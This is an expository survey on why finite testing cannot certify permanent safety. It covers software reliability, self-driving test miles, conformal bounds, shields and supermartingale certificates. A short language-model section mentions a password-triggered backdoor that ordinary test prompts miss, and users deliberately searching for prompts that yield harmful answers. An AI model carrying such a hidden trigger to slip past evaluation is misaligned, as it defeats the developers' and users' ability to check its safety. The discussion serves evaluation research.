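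Such a system fails once in 10¹⁰ hours on average. Waiting for one failure would take about 1.14 million years with a single copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. Butler and Finelli note that budgets rarely allow more than ten copies. By the three-over-N bound, a test with no failures would have to last 3 × 10¹⁰ hours to support the requirement with 95 percent confidence.

Engineers had hoped to do better by extrapolating with reliability growth models, which fit a curve to the falling failure rate as programmers find and fix bugs. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as programmers removed the first six bugs. The fitted curve reaches the target after 23 bugs, but finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs they considered, that time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

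Frequent bugs appear first, so each fix improves reliability less than the one before. In a command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, after 40 failures the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times.

Systems that act rarely are easier to test. If a controller receives one input an hour and a tester can try ten a second, the expected wait for a failure at the same target falls to 32 years. With one input a day, it is about 16 months. Butler and Finelli set such cases aside because they are seldom real-time systems, but these cases matter. An emergency shutdown system in a power plant may act only a few times in its life, and 30,000 tests without a failure are enough to show that it fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*,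 likewise argues that software reliability can be measured in at least one meaningful case, though doing so is probably not practical in all.

Faster computers have since made much larger tests possible. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) looks back at the pair's earlier work and finds its basic message still valid. Simulation had made tests easier to run, but the doubt had shifted to whether the test equipment and the program that judges the answers are correct. Requirements had also become stricter. The protection system for a proposed British reactor was required to fail at most once in a billion demands, a hundred times stricter than the requirement for the Sizewell B reactor 20 years earlier.

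Littlewood and Strigini also distinguished evidence that software is perfect from evidence that it has a particular low failure rate. Careful design and proof are evidence of perfection because they aim to remove every bug. For the ramp, they justify putting prior weight on q = 0. Only this kind of evidence helps with an always specification, since every positive q eventually leads to a slip.

### Test miles for self-driving cars

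In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock applied the same calculation to self-driving cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

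A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would average three deaths in 275 million miles, and would pass this test by having none only 5 percent of the time. A fleet twice as safe would pass only 22 percent of the time. Kalra and Paddock therefore also calculated the distance needed to test cars that do have fatal crashes. Estimating their death rate to within 20 percent takes 8.8 billion miles. If they are 20 percent safer than human drivers, a test with an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference takes 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet.

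Ten years later, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has driven about the shortest of these distances. It reports over 270 million miles without a driver through June 2026. Quartz (2026) reported a total of over 220 million through March, so the fleet now adds roughly 50 million miles a quarter. At that pace, reaching 11 billion miles would take more than 50 years.

The 275-million-mile calculation requires a record without deaths. Waymo instead compares itself with human drivers on injuries, which are more frequent and so easier to measure. It reports 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injury or worse, or 55 fewer than human drivers would have had over the same distance. That works out to about 3 crashes, compared with an expected 58. If the 58 is accurate, the reduction is at least about 87 percent with 95 percent confidence. This is strong evidence about serious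 injuries in general, but the effect on deaths alone is much less certain.

### Conformal bounds for learned controllers

A learned controller for a robot or drone raises the further problem that nobody has an exact model of how the system moves. Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, handle this with conformal prediction, which turns a model's past errors into a margin for its next one. If 90 percent of past errors were below 2 centimetres, the next error will also be below about 2 centimetres with 90 percent probability, provided that it comes from the same source as the others. Their method checks a policy as follows:

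1. A neural network learns to predict the next state from the current state and action.
2. The policy runs 1,000 times in the real system. The errors in the predictions give a margin for each step, chosen so that a whole run of K steps stays within the margins with probability 0.9.
3. For 2,000 new starting states, the method computes the predicted run with its margins and checks that it never touches an unsafe state.

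If a share v of those starting states passes, the theorem puts the probability of staying safe for K steps at no less than

(v − 0.030) × 0.9 × 0.95.

The 0.030 allows for checking only 2,000 starting states, and the 0.95 for the confidence level. Even if every starting state passes, the result is only 0.83. The theorem also assumes that the margins hold with probability 0.9 from each starting state separately, while conformal prediction guarantees this only on average over starting states. With the weaker guarantee, one must subtract 0.1 instead of multiplying by 0.9, which makes little difference when nearly every starting state passes.

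In cart-pole, Ma and colleagues obtained useful guarantees for at least 50 steps, while none of the five other methods they tested had any beyond 20 steps. Two of those methods did well on some drone tasks, but only because their drones had learned to stay more or less in place.

The horizon still depends on the amount of data. One version of the method divides the 10 percent error allowance equally among the K steps. With 1,000 calibration runs, this works for up to 100 steps. Beyond that, each step's share of the allowance is too small for 1,000 runs to support, and the margins become infinite.

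For a finished policy, counting failures can give a stronger guarantee than the margins do. If all 1,000 calibration runs were safe, the three-over-N bound on whole runs would guarantee a safety probability of at least 0.997 over the same horizon. The margins are more useful during training, when Ma and colleagues use them to steer the policy towards behaviour they can verify over a longer horizon.

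Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, also use their bounds to guide training. They use sampled runs to construct a strict and a more lenient estimate of the region where the policy is safe. Safety is uncertain in states that only the lenient estimate includes, so they generate more of these states for the learner to practise on.

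### How a finite sample can support a claim about forever

In the doorway example, suppose the designer knows that the dock is permanently safe, so the only risk is the drive through the doorway. If 1,000 drives all succeed, then with 95 percent confidence, q is below 0.003 and a robot that drives to the dock stays in the room forever with probability at least 0.997. Both the trials and the risky steps are finite in number.

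Wu and colleagues turned this idea into a general method. As in their theorem on permanent safety, the system has continuous states and random disturbances, such as gusts of wind, from a known bounded set. The policy is already fixed, and the designer knows the rule that gives the next state, but not how likely each disturbance is. The method has three steps:

1. From the rule and the set of disturbances alone, it computes a core of permanently safe states, called a robust invariant set. This step uses no samples.
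2. It looks for a function h that is positive on some region of safe states and at most 0 outside the safe states. Until the system enters the core, h has to grow by at least a fixed factor at each step. Since h has an upper limit, the growth can continue for at most some number K of steps before the system reaches the core.
3. It enforces this growth only for M sampled disturbances.

If h has m adjustable coefficients, it is enough to take

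M ≥ (2/ε) · (ln(1/δ) + m).

With confidence 1 − δ, the growth condition then holds with probability at least 1 − ε at each step, from every state in the region where h is above a chosen positive level. The system therefore stays safe forever with probability at least

(1 − ε)^K.

The bound does not go to 0 as the mission gets longer, because the exponent K counts the steps needed to reach the core rather than the steps in the mission.

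In the first example, the core covers 10 percent of the safe region. With ε = 0.03 and 99.9 percent confidence, the method needs about 1,530 samples if h is a full polynomial of degree 4 in two variables. It gives some guarantee for 87 percent of the safe region, but the guarantee weakens with distance from the core. It is 0.97 for states that need one step to reach the core, 0.86 for those that need five, and 0.63 for those that need fifteen. An earlier method by some of the same researchers gives a guarantee of 0.97^K for a mission of K steps, which is below 0.05 after 100 steps.

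Much of the gain arises because extreme disturbances are rare in this example. Disturbances can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, but about 95 percent are within 0.14 of zero. A worst-case calculation has to allow for the extremes, so it certifies nothing outside the core. Across nine test systems, the share of the safe region with a guarantee of at least 0.8 ranged from 19 to 98 percent.

The claim that the core is permanent rests entirely on the rule and the set of possible disturbances, not on the samples. The rule and the set specify what can happen, much as a transition graph does. Shields use the same kind of knowledge to block actions that could lead out of a safe set. If a gust stronger than the assumed maximum occurs once in a billion steps, the core may not be permanent, and the true probability of staying safe forever may be 0. The 1,530 samples would almost certainly not include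 such a gust.

Using the method on the ramp would require knowing beforehand whether the brake can slip. If the brake can slip and there is no ledge, no core exists, so the method certifies nothing. If the brake cannot slip, the ramp itself is the core and no samples are needed.

### Language models and billions of uses

Because so many people use a language model, its developer faces much the same problem as if the model had to run forever. Suppose the developer tests the model on 10,000 prompts drawn at random from those users send, and none of the answers is harmful. The developer can then be 95 percent confident that fewer than 3 prompts in 10,000 lead to a harmful answer. That bound still allows up to 300,000 harmful answers if users send a billion prompts.

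| Clean test prompts | Upper bound on the rate | Harmful answers allowed in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.003 | 3 million |
| 10,000 | 0.0003 | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 0.000003 | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 10⁻⁹ | 1 |

The developer would need about 58 billion clean tests to guarantee a 95 percent chance of no harmful answer in a billion uses.

Testing a language model is far faster than testing an aircraft because many copies can run at once. But a person or program has to judge the answers, and Butler and Finelli noted that this can take much longer than producing them. If the judge recognises only half of the harmful answers, the bound doubles to 6/N. If it never recognises a certain kind of harm, finding no violations is no evidence about that kind of harm.

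N also has to be the number of independent prompts. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 always produces a harmful answer and the others never do. A test with 10,000 prompts has about a 90 percent chance of missing the harmful one. Asking each of those prompts 100 times gives a million answers, but the chance of missing it is still about 90 percent.

Developers can learn more from each prompt by estimating how likely a harmful answer is, instead of only recording whether one appeared. They can compute the probability of a specific harmful text from the model's output probabilities, even if it is one in a billion. They can then measure how the highest probability grows with the number of prompts and extrapolate. If it were 10⁻⁹ among 100 prompts, 10⁻⁷ among 1,000 and 10⁻⁵ among 10,000, the same trend would give 10⁻³ among 100,000, which would warn the developer before any harmful answer appeared.

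Such a forecast is useful, but it isn't a bound, because it depends on the trend continuing, as the reliability growth models did. If a model misbehaves only when a prompt contains a particular password, ordinary prompts may show no trend, and the forecast will miss the problem.

Updates add to the difficulty, because a record without failures applies only to the version that produced it. Littlewood and Strigini observed that a bad fix can make a program less reliable by any amount, so confidence in a corrected program requires another long run without failures. The same caution seems to apply to language models, because retraining can change a model's answers to many prompts at once.

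### When the inputs in use differ from the test

All the bounds above assume that test cases resemble real ones. Prashant and Easwaran call it a trivial assumption that runs sampled in training represent those in deployment, although they also list differences between the two among the obstacles to safety. The assumption is strong for most systems outside a laboratory. For example, Quartz notes that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped, so their record does not directly apply to country roads.

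More samples reduce the uncertainty in a bound, but they do not correct a mismatch. If no kind of input is more than r times as common in use as in the test, the failure rate in use is at most r times the rate under test conditions, and the bound becomes

3r/N.

With r = 10, the developer can make up for the mismatch by running ten times as many tests. But some kinds of input may occur in use and never in the test, and then no finite r exists. If these inputs make up 1 percent of all uses, the failure rate could be 1 percent even after a billion clean tests, because every such input might cause a failure.

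For language models, users create some of the mismatch deliberately. A user who wants a harmful answer can keep rewriting a prompt until it works. This isn't difficult just because only one in a billion random prompts produces a harmful answer, since the user is searching for the exceptions rather than sampling at random.

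## Proofs and shields: certainty from a model

Tests can bound how often a system fails, but they cannot show that it never will. Many researchers conclude that certainty has to come from knowledge of the system. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody can certify a policy as safe without assuming something about how the unknown system behaves. Its method assumes that the true system lies within a known distance of a nominal model, and that some policy is acceptably safe for every system within that distance.

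For an always specification in a finite environment, a designer can compute a shield from the transition graph alone. A shield is a program that blocks any action after which permanent safety is no longer certain.

### Computing a shield

The designer first finds the states from which the robot can stay safe forever. The method described earlier does this by repeatedly discarding risky actions and then states with no actions left. The remaining states form the largest invariant safe set, in which every state has at least one action that is certain to keep the robot in the set. The shield allows exactly those actions.

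The doorway robot has four states, and only the corridor is unsafe. The first pass discards the action of driving when the robot is in the doorway, because it might roll into the corridor. The robot can still wait in the doorway, so the doorway stays in the set and the computation ends.

Now suppose the doorway floor slopes, so that a waiting robot might also roll into the corridor. The first pass discards both actions in the doorway and removes that state. Driving from the bench leads to the doorway, so the second pass discards that action too, and the shield has to stop the robot at the bench.

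| State | Allowed on a level floor | Allowed on a sloping floor |
|---|---|---|
| Bench | Wait, drive | Wait |
| Doorway | Wait | Nothing (outside the set) |
| Dock | Wait, drive | Wait, drive |
| Corridor | Nothing (unsafe) | Nothing (unsafe) |

The shield avoids the impossibility results because its computation never uses the size of q. The shield is the same whether the wheel catches once in ten drives or once in a billion. On the ramp, if the designer knows that brake 2 can slip and brake 1 cannot, no trials are needed to compute a shield that blocks brake 2. If both brakes can slip, the ramp is not in the invariant set, and no shield can keep the robot safe there.

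The shield also blocks no more than it must. Suppose a policy takes an action that might lead out of the set. The system may then land in a state that the computation removed, where every action might lead to an unsafe state or to one removed earlier. After finitely many such steps it may reach an unsafe state, so the policy satisfies the specification with probability below 1. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, call such shields safe, because they make every policy safe, and maximally permissive, because they never interfere with a policy that is already safe.

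### The original experiments

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought the idea to reinforcement learning. It treats safety as a game in which the environment may do anything that a coarse model allows, and the shield must keep the system safe regardless. The states from which the shield can always win form the invariant set.

One example is a hot water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second, and up to 1 litre per second flows out. To limit wear, the valve has to stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change. Opening it could therefore add 6 litres before it can close again, so the shield blocks opening above 93 litres. Closing it could drain 3 litres before it can reopen, so the shield keeps it open until the tank holds 4 litres. The resulting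 game has 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second.

The learner had to save energy without knowing how consumption depends on the water level. It found an optimal policy with or without the shield, but considerably faster with it. In a driving task, a learner without a shield was still crashing into walls at the end of training, while the shielded one never crashed. In the video game *Seaquest*, the shield made a submarine surface before its oxygen ran out, and the learner's performance stayed about the same.

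When a shield blocks actions, the learner still faces an ordinary environment, only with fewer actions. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that any learning algorithm that converges in ordinary environments therefore still converges with a shield. A PAC guarantee for discounted reward also carries over. The designer can thus get a guarantee of permanent safety from the model and a separate guarantee of good performance from data.

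Ordinary reinforcement learning gives no safety guarantees during or after training, as Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) note in their review *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. A shield covers both periods, so the robot doesn't have to learn by falling off the ramp. But some shields let the learner choose freely and then replace its unsafe choices. A learner trained this way may never learn to avoid those choices, so the shield has to stay on after training.

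### If the model is wrong

A shield's guarantee holds only if the model includes every transition that can really happen. If the designer believes that brake 1 cannot slip but it slips once in a million steps, the shield allows brake 1 and the robot's satisfaction probability is 0.

The opposite mistake, including transitions that never happen in reality, is much less serious. It makes the invariant set smaller and the shield more restrictive, but the robot stays safe. A designer who is unsure whether a transition can happen should therefore include it in the model.

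In the game that Alshiekh and colleagues construct, an event outside the model counts as a win for the shield, because the shield only has to work in environments that fit the model. From then on the shield blocks nothing. The shield detects the mismatch automatically, so the designer could use such events to trigger an alarm. On the ramp, however, the first mismatch would be the fall, so the alarm would come too late to prevent it.

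Alshiekh and colleagues regard the need for a model as the main drawback of their approach, but an unavoidable one. If the safe actions depend on the state of the environment, the shield needs information about which actions are safe in which states.

### Allowing some risk

A shield that requires complete certainty never lets the doorway robot drive through the doorway, even if q is one in a billion, so the robot never reaches the dock. Heck and colleagues warn that a shield of this kind may block most actions because of tiny probabilities.

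A shield that allows some risk has to limit the total risk over the whole run. Limiting only the immediate risk of each action, say to below one in a thousand, fails over an endless run because small risks can add up to near-certain failure, as they do with a nearly perfect brake.

Allowing some risk is harder than allowing none. Heck and colleagues prove that for any risk limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is an environment with five states in which no shield is both safe and maximally permissive. Suppose a coin toss sends a robot to the left or the right, and on each side it can either stop or drive into a pit. If the designer accepts a risk of 0.5, a policy that drives into the pit only on the left is acceptable, as is one that does so only on the right. But a shield that allows both policies also allows one that drives into the pit on both sides and so always fails. When the robot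 is on the left, the shield cannot observe what the policy would have done on the right, so it has to rule out one of the two acceptable policies in advance.

### Shields from learned probabilities

In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) compute shields for environments with unknown transition probabilities. They sample every state-action pair and calculate a confidence interval for each transition probability. The shield tracks a budget, the probability of violation the policy is still allowed. At each step, it allows only choices for which the expected remaining budget, in the worst case within the intervals, is no larger than the current budget.

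Suppose the samples show that the doorway robot's q is between 0.09 and 0.11, and the designer accepts a 10 percent risk of ever leaving the room. In the worst case, driving through the doorway carries an 11 percent risk, which is too high. The shield therefore lets the robot drive with probability at most 0.1/0.11, or about 0.91, and otherwise makes it wait in the doorway forever. With more samples, the interval shrinks towards 0.1 and the robot may drive almost every time.

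Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the method on six environments, with up to 20,000 samples per state-action pair and 95 percent confidence. Their shields met the required safety probability throughout. Shields built by treating the estimated probabilities as exact earned good rewards but often fell short of the required safety probability when there were few samples. The safety figures come from only 15 test episodes per run, too few to check a requirement of 95 percent closely. In one environment, a version of *Pacman* with slippery floors, the confidence intervals from small samples were too wide to construct any shield.

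Confidence intervals alone would not help on the ramp. Even for a brake with no recorded failures, the interval for the failure probability extends above 0, and in the worst case that probability uses up the whole budget. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore assume that either the graph or p_min is known.

Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, also assume a known graph, but they estimate the probabilities while the learner trains and update the shield every 1,000 episodes. The shield normally blocks an action if, on a cautious estimate, even the best continuation has more than a 5 percent chance of violating the specification within a fixed number of steps.

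The choice of lookahead can decide whether the shield works. In their crossroads environment, the learner chooses at the start between a safe road and a more rewarding one whose risk is deferred. Either road takes 100 steps. In their gravity environment, the learner earns more by visiting checkpoints close to a gravity well that it must not fall into. The table shows how often the final policy's episodes were unsafe:

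| Lookahead in steps | Crossroads, unsafe | Gravity, unsafe | Gravity, reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 40.1% | 99.2% | 30.35 |
| 6 | 40.1% | 47.1% | 24.61 |
| 75 | 40.1% | 6.9% | 13.55 |
| 100 | 0.0% | 4.0% | 8.27 |
| 200 | 0.0% | 1.5% | 1.24 |

At the crossroads, a shield that looked 75 steps ahead was no better than no shield. An invariant set has no lookahead limit, because repeatedly removing states accounts for dangers any number of steps away.

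The learned shield also gives up some safety during training. A cautious shield can block actions merely because it has no data on them, and then it never gets the data. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the learner ignore the shield in 5 percent of its steps and choose at random from all actions.

### Certificates for a finished policy

A company may already have a policy and want a proof that it works. Akshay and colleagues ask whether samples can provide one when the policy is supposed to reach a target almost surely. If the transition probabilities are known, the usual certificate is a ranking supermartingale. It assigns each state s a number V(s) that meets two conditions:

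- V(s) is never negative.
- From every state outside the target, the expected value of V after one step is lower than V(s) by at least some fixed c > 0.

For example, suppose a robot drives from the bench to a jammed door, which opens with probability 0.1 on each push and lets the robot through to the dock. Let V be 11 at the bench, 10 at the door and 0 at the dock. From the bench, the number falls from 11 to 10. At the door, its expected value after one push is

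0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9,

which is again lower by 1. So V is a ranking supermartingale with c = 1.

To see why this proves that the robot arrives, suppose it had a probability r > 0 of never arriving. We average V over all runs, keeping a run's value fixed once it reaches the dock. At every step, at least a fraction r of the runs would still be on their way, so the average would fall by at least r. The average starts at 11, so after more than 11/r steps it would be negative, which is impossible.

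Each number in this example is the expected number of steps to the dock. In a finite environment, this expected number is finite if the policy reaches the target almost surely from every state, so every such policy has a certificate.

### Why no fixed budget is enough

As mentioned earlier, Akshay and colleagues proved that no number of samples fixed in advance is enough to find such a certificate or to check one. Suppose the door opens with an unknown probability q. A learner that has never seen it open cannot tell whether it is jammed or welded shut, and for a welded door no certificate exists. To produce a correct certificate with probability at least 1 − δ, they argue, the learner needs

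N ≥ 1 + ln(δ/(1 − p)) / ln(1 − q)

samples, where p is the chance that the robot's first step does not take it to the door. With p = 0 and δ = 0.05, this is 2,996 samples for q = 0.001 and about 3 million for q = 0.000001. The bound grows without limit as q shrinks.

The argument needs a small correction, because a learner could guess a certificate. The numbers 2, 1 and 0 for the bench, door and dock are a valid certificate for every positive q, with c = q. The bound holds almost unchanged if the learner must also avoid certifying a welded door.

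Guessing can be ruled out in another way. Suppose the robot starts in room A, and rooms A and B each have a jammed door that opens with probability q. In one environment, A's door leads to B and B's door leads to the dock. In the other, A's door leads to the dock and B's door leads to A. A certificate must give the higher number to the room further from the dock, so no certificate is valid in both environments. Until a door opens, the learner can only guess, as with the two levers. The same lower bound of ln(2δ)/ln(1 − q) samples therefore applies, and the impossibility theorem still holds.

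Checking a certificate is no easier. The numbers 2, 1 and 0 are valid if and only if the door can open. As long as the door stays shut, someone who receives these numbers can't tell from the samples whether they are valid.

### Carrying a certificate over to the real system

Suppose a learner estimates the transition probabilities and computes a certificate V for the resulting model. Let η be the sum of the absolute errors in all the probabilities, and let B be the largest value of V. The errors can change the expected value of V after one step by at most Bη. So if V falls by at least c per step in the model, it falls by at least c − Bη in reality. Akshay and colleagues conclude that V is valid for the real system whenever

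η < c/B.

For the jammed door, c is 1 and B is 11, so a total error below 1/11, or about 0.09, is small enough.

The designer can use p_min to bound B before taking any samples. Let D be the largest number of steps on a shortest path to the target from any state. From anywhere, the policy then has a chance of at least p_min^D of reaching the target within D steps, so the expected time to reach it is at most D/p_min^D. The learned model may underestimate some probabilities, so Akshay and colleagues replace p_min by p_min/2. They prove that a learner can find a valid certificate with probability at least 1 − δ, using a number of samples that is polynomial in the numbers of states and actions, ln(1/δ) and

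D / (p_min/2)^D.

This last quantity grows exponentially with D. With p_min = 0.1, it is 800 for D = 2, 16 million for D = 5 and about 10¹⁴ for D = 10. The jammed door has D = 2, but its actual B is only 11. The learner doesn't know D either, and without further information it has to assume that D is the number of states minus one. Akshay and colleagues leave open whether the exponential growth is necessary.

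They also remark that p_min is used only to bound B in advance. A learner without p_min could therefore keep sampling, compute V and B from its current model, and stop once it is confident that η is below 1/B. Confidence sequences would keep its confidence level valid despite the repeated checks. The learner would eventually stop if the policy reaches the target almost surely from every state, and its certificate would be valid with high probability. Nobody could say beforehand how long this would take, and with a welded door the learner would never stop.

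### Why the result matters for staying safe

The jammed door and the brake pose the same statistical problem, since the learner has to find out whether q is 0 or merely small. The robot gets through the door if q is positive, and a single opening proves that it is. But the robot stays on the ramp forever only if q is 0, which no event can confirm. A learner that keeps trying can therefore certify that the robot will reach its target, but not that it will stay safe forever.

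Ranking supermartingales apply to the ramp, but only to prove failure. If a brake slips with probability q = 0.0001 and the target is the ground below, then V = 10,000 on the ramp and V = 0 on the ground form a certificate that the robot will almost surely fall off. G g is therefore satisfied with probability 0.

Many reaching tasks also contain a safety task. If a building has a corridor that a robot cannot return from, a robot that must almost surely reach the dock must never enter that corridor. The corridor also rules out a ranking supermartingale, because the definition requires V to fall from every state outside the target, including states the policy never visits. One could apply the definition only to states the policy can reach, but that requires knowing that the policy never enters the corridor, which is an always specification.

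The transfer condition does not extend to permanent safety either. A certificate for reaching a target has a margin, the drop of c per step, which can absorb small errors in the model. The corresponding certificate for safety gives each state an upper bound on the probability of ever leaving the safe states, and requires only that this bound not rise on average. For a robot holding a perfect brake, the bound is 0 at every step, so there is no drop to absorb an error. If the brake slips with probability q = 0.0001 per step, the true probability of ever leaving the safe states is 1. A certificate of permanent safety carries over from the model only if the real system, like the model, has no transitions out of the invariant set. A shield depends on the same condition.

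## Whether the worst case arises in practice

The impossibility proofs set q as small as necessary, and a designer with one particular robot may reasonably ask whether any real brake behaves like that. Researchers disagree about this, mostly over which assumptions they will accept. Akshay and colleagues call a known p_min a mild restriction, and assuming it removes their impossibility result. Yang and colleagues think it unacceptable that a learned policy may be far from optimal after any finite number of samples where strong guarantees are required, as in traffic control, robotics and autonomous vehicles.

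### The case that hard environments are artificial

In the proofs, the slip probability q is chosen after N is fixed. In practice, a brake's q depends on its materials and wear, not on the test plan. A given test misleads only if q is small enough for the testers to miss the fault but large enough for the brake to slip during the robot's life. Testers will notice a brake that slips once in a hundred uses, and if it slips once in 10¹⁵ uses, the owner will scrap the robot long before a slip is likely.

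The pairs of environments are also contrived. The two levers are exact mirror images, so the learner has no reason to prefer either, whereas in practice a designer usually has some idea which lever leads to the ledge.

The simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear optimisation, takes exponentially many steps on problems constructed to be hard for it, but it is fast on almost all the problems people use it to solve. The impossibility theorems might similarly describe worst cases that rarely arise in practice.

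The comparison with the simplex method has a weakness. Users notice when the simplex method is slow, but they may not notice when a learner has missed a rare slip, because it still finishes on time with no recorded violations.

### The case that rare failures are the ones that remain

Rare failures can occur without an adversary. Engineers find and fix the frequent failures first, as in the software cases described earlier, so the failures left after testing tend to be too rare for the tests to reveal.

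Learning can make this worse because a learner uses test records to choose among many options. Suppose a robot has 1,000 brakes, of which one is perfect and the other 999 each slip with probability q = 0.001 per use. If the learner tests each brake 1,000 times, about 367 of the faulty brakes will never slip. A learner that picks at random among the brakes that never slipped has about a 1 in 368 chance of picking the perfect one.

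Ashok and colleagues think p_min is often known, but they expect rare behaviour to be the next bottleneck for their method. They observe that many systems can reach any state from any other but rarely do some things.

### Fifteen algorithms on the two levers

Yang and colleagues tested whether existing algorithms need more samples in practice as q falls. They built 15 algorithms by combining each of five schemes for turning a formula into rewards with each of three standard learners: Q-learning, double Q-learning and SARSA. One scheme came from Sadigh and colleagues, one from Bozkurt and colleagues and three from Hahn and colleagues.

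The first task was to reach the ledge in the lever environment. Yang and colleagues tested five values of q, the probability that a pull moves the robot, from 0.1 to 0.001, and 21 values of the number of samples, from 10 to 100,000. They counted a run as a success if the learned policy was within 0.1 of the best. They repeated each setting until the standard deviation of the estimated success rate was at most 0.01, which can take up to 2,500 runs.

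The second task was to reach a goal on a grid where some cells trap the robot forever. On the other cells, a move succeeds with probability between 0.1 and 0.4, and otherwise the robot stays where it is. The learners had between 3,540 and 90,000 samples, or up to 150,000 if they had not converged by then.

For Q-learning with the scheme of Bozkurt and colleagues, the success rate on the levers rose from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve at every q, and later for smaller q. It started at 0 rather than 1/2 presumably because an untrained learner always chose the wrong lever by default. Results were similar for the other algorithms and on the grid.

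Yang and colleagues write that the number of samples needed for a success rate of 0.9 "grows exponentially" as q falls. Their own lower bound grows much more slowly:

| q | Minimum number of samples for a success rate of 0.9 |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16 |
| 0.0316 | 51 |
| 0.01 | 161 |
| 0.00316 | 509 |
| 0.001 | 1,609 |

Each q is about a third of the one before, so the bound roughly triples from each row to the next. It grows exponentially with the number of rows, but only in proportion to 1/q. The word "exponentially" is probably a loose description of this pattern.

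Exponential growth in 1/q would not fit the experiment. If the required number only doubled between q = 0.1 and q = 0.0316, exponential growth would multiply it by more than 10¹³ by q = 0.001. Yet Yang and colleagues chose settings with which all the algorithms converged within 100,000 steps. The growth may still be somewhat steeper than 1/q, since the bound is only a minimum.

None of the 15 algorithms in the experiment avoids the dependence on q, which supports the theorem. But the experiment cannot show how common small values of q are in practice. The first environment is taken from the proof, and the smallest transition probability in the second is 0.1, so none of its transitions are rare.

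### Nine benchmarks where good policies appeared early

Palasamudram and colleagues ran their staged algorithm on nine environments from a standard collection, mostly models of network and coordination protocols. The task in each was to reach a target. They ran ten trials per environment, with a limit of 36 hours on one processor core.

The learned policy's success probability settled within 0.01 of the optimal value at stage 2 in six of the nine environments, at stage 1 in two and at stage 7 in one. The table gives the results for eight of the nine. Its last column gives the width of the interval Ashok and colleagues obtained for the best satisfaction probability after 30 minutes on the same benchmark, when their learner knew p_min but not the transition graph.

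| Benchmark | States | Transitions seen | Best probability | Samples until the policy settled | Width of interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 272 | 98% | 1.00 | 397,467 | 0.17 |
| CSMA (shared network channel) | 1,038 | 93% | 0.50 | 569,282,328 | 0.29 |
| IJ 3 (self-stabilising ring) | 7 | 71% | 1.00 | 55 | 0.002 |
| IJ 10 | 1,023 | 99.8% | 1.00 | 822,547 | 0.54 |
| Pacman | 498 | 48% | 0.55 | 9,950,147 | 0.009 |
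| Dining philosophers | 956 | 35% | 1.00 | 35,487 | 1 |
| Rabin (mutual exclusion) | 27,766 | 2% | 1.00 | 453,868 | 0.03 |
| Zeroconf (network addresses) | 670 | 13% | 0.00 | 11,732 | 0.06 |

The ninth benchmark, a model of the FireWire cable standard with 623 states, settled after about 3.4 million samples. Ashok and colleagues used a much larger version.

These results are encouraging for anyone who only needs a policy that works. On the dining philosophers benchmark, the learner had an optimal policy after about 35,000 samples, but its upper and lower bounds began to converge only around stage 16. Ashok and colleagues likewise had no information about this benchmark's value after 30 minutes. A good policy can therefore be easy to find but hard to verify. Palasamudram and colleagues could recognise the early policies as optimal because they knew the correct answer, whereas a user with an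 unknown environment would see only the wide bounds.

Some of the successes may also reflect easy tasks. In Zeroconf the best probability is 0 to two decimal places, so every policy is practically optimal and finding an optimal one early is not evidence of effective learning. In six other benchmarks the best probability is 1, but the results table does not include a random policy's score for comparison. CSMA and Pacman, which needed the most samples, are probably more informative.

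The smallest transition probabilities are not listed, so it is unclear at which stage the theoretical guarantee began to apply. At stage 2 the learner's guess at p_min is still 1/4. The program also contains a shortcut that relies on no transition being very rare. It ends a run as stuck after S² steps without a new state, where S is the number of states. For a brake on a ramp, with one safe and one unsafe state, the limit is four steps. If the chance of a slip at each step is q = 0.0001, a four-step run has a 0.04 percent chance of containing one.

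Most importantly, all nine tasks require reaching a target. In the Rabin benchmark, the learner saw only 2 percent of the transitions, which was enough because it needed just one reliable route to the target. For an "always" specification, any unseen transition that the policy could ever take would also matter, because it might lead out of the safe states.

### What an unknown graph costs on benchmarks

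Ashok and colleagues' experiments come closer to the difficulty with safety, because their learner has to rule out transitions as well as find them. When given the graph, the learner narrowed the interval to a width below 0.1 within six minutes on 14 of the 16 problems, and found the exact value on eight of those.

Without the graph, the learner made no progress on five problems, and on four of them it did not complete its first batch of 10,000 simulated runs. A run that enters an apparent loop can end only when the learner has enough evidence that the loop has no exit. Not knowing the graph therefore hindered learning in these benchmarks, even though the learner was told p_min and the designers had not planted any rare failures.

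Meggendorfer and colleagues explain why knowing the graph helps so much when the task is to reach a target. All states in an end component have the same value, whatever the sizes of the nonzero probabilities, so the learner need not estimate the transitions inside it, even the rare ones. The difficulty comes from rare transitions that lead out of the component, especially when their existence is unknown.

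### Tiny probabilities that are not rare failures

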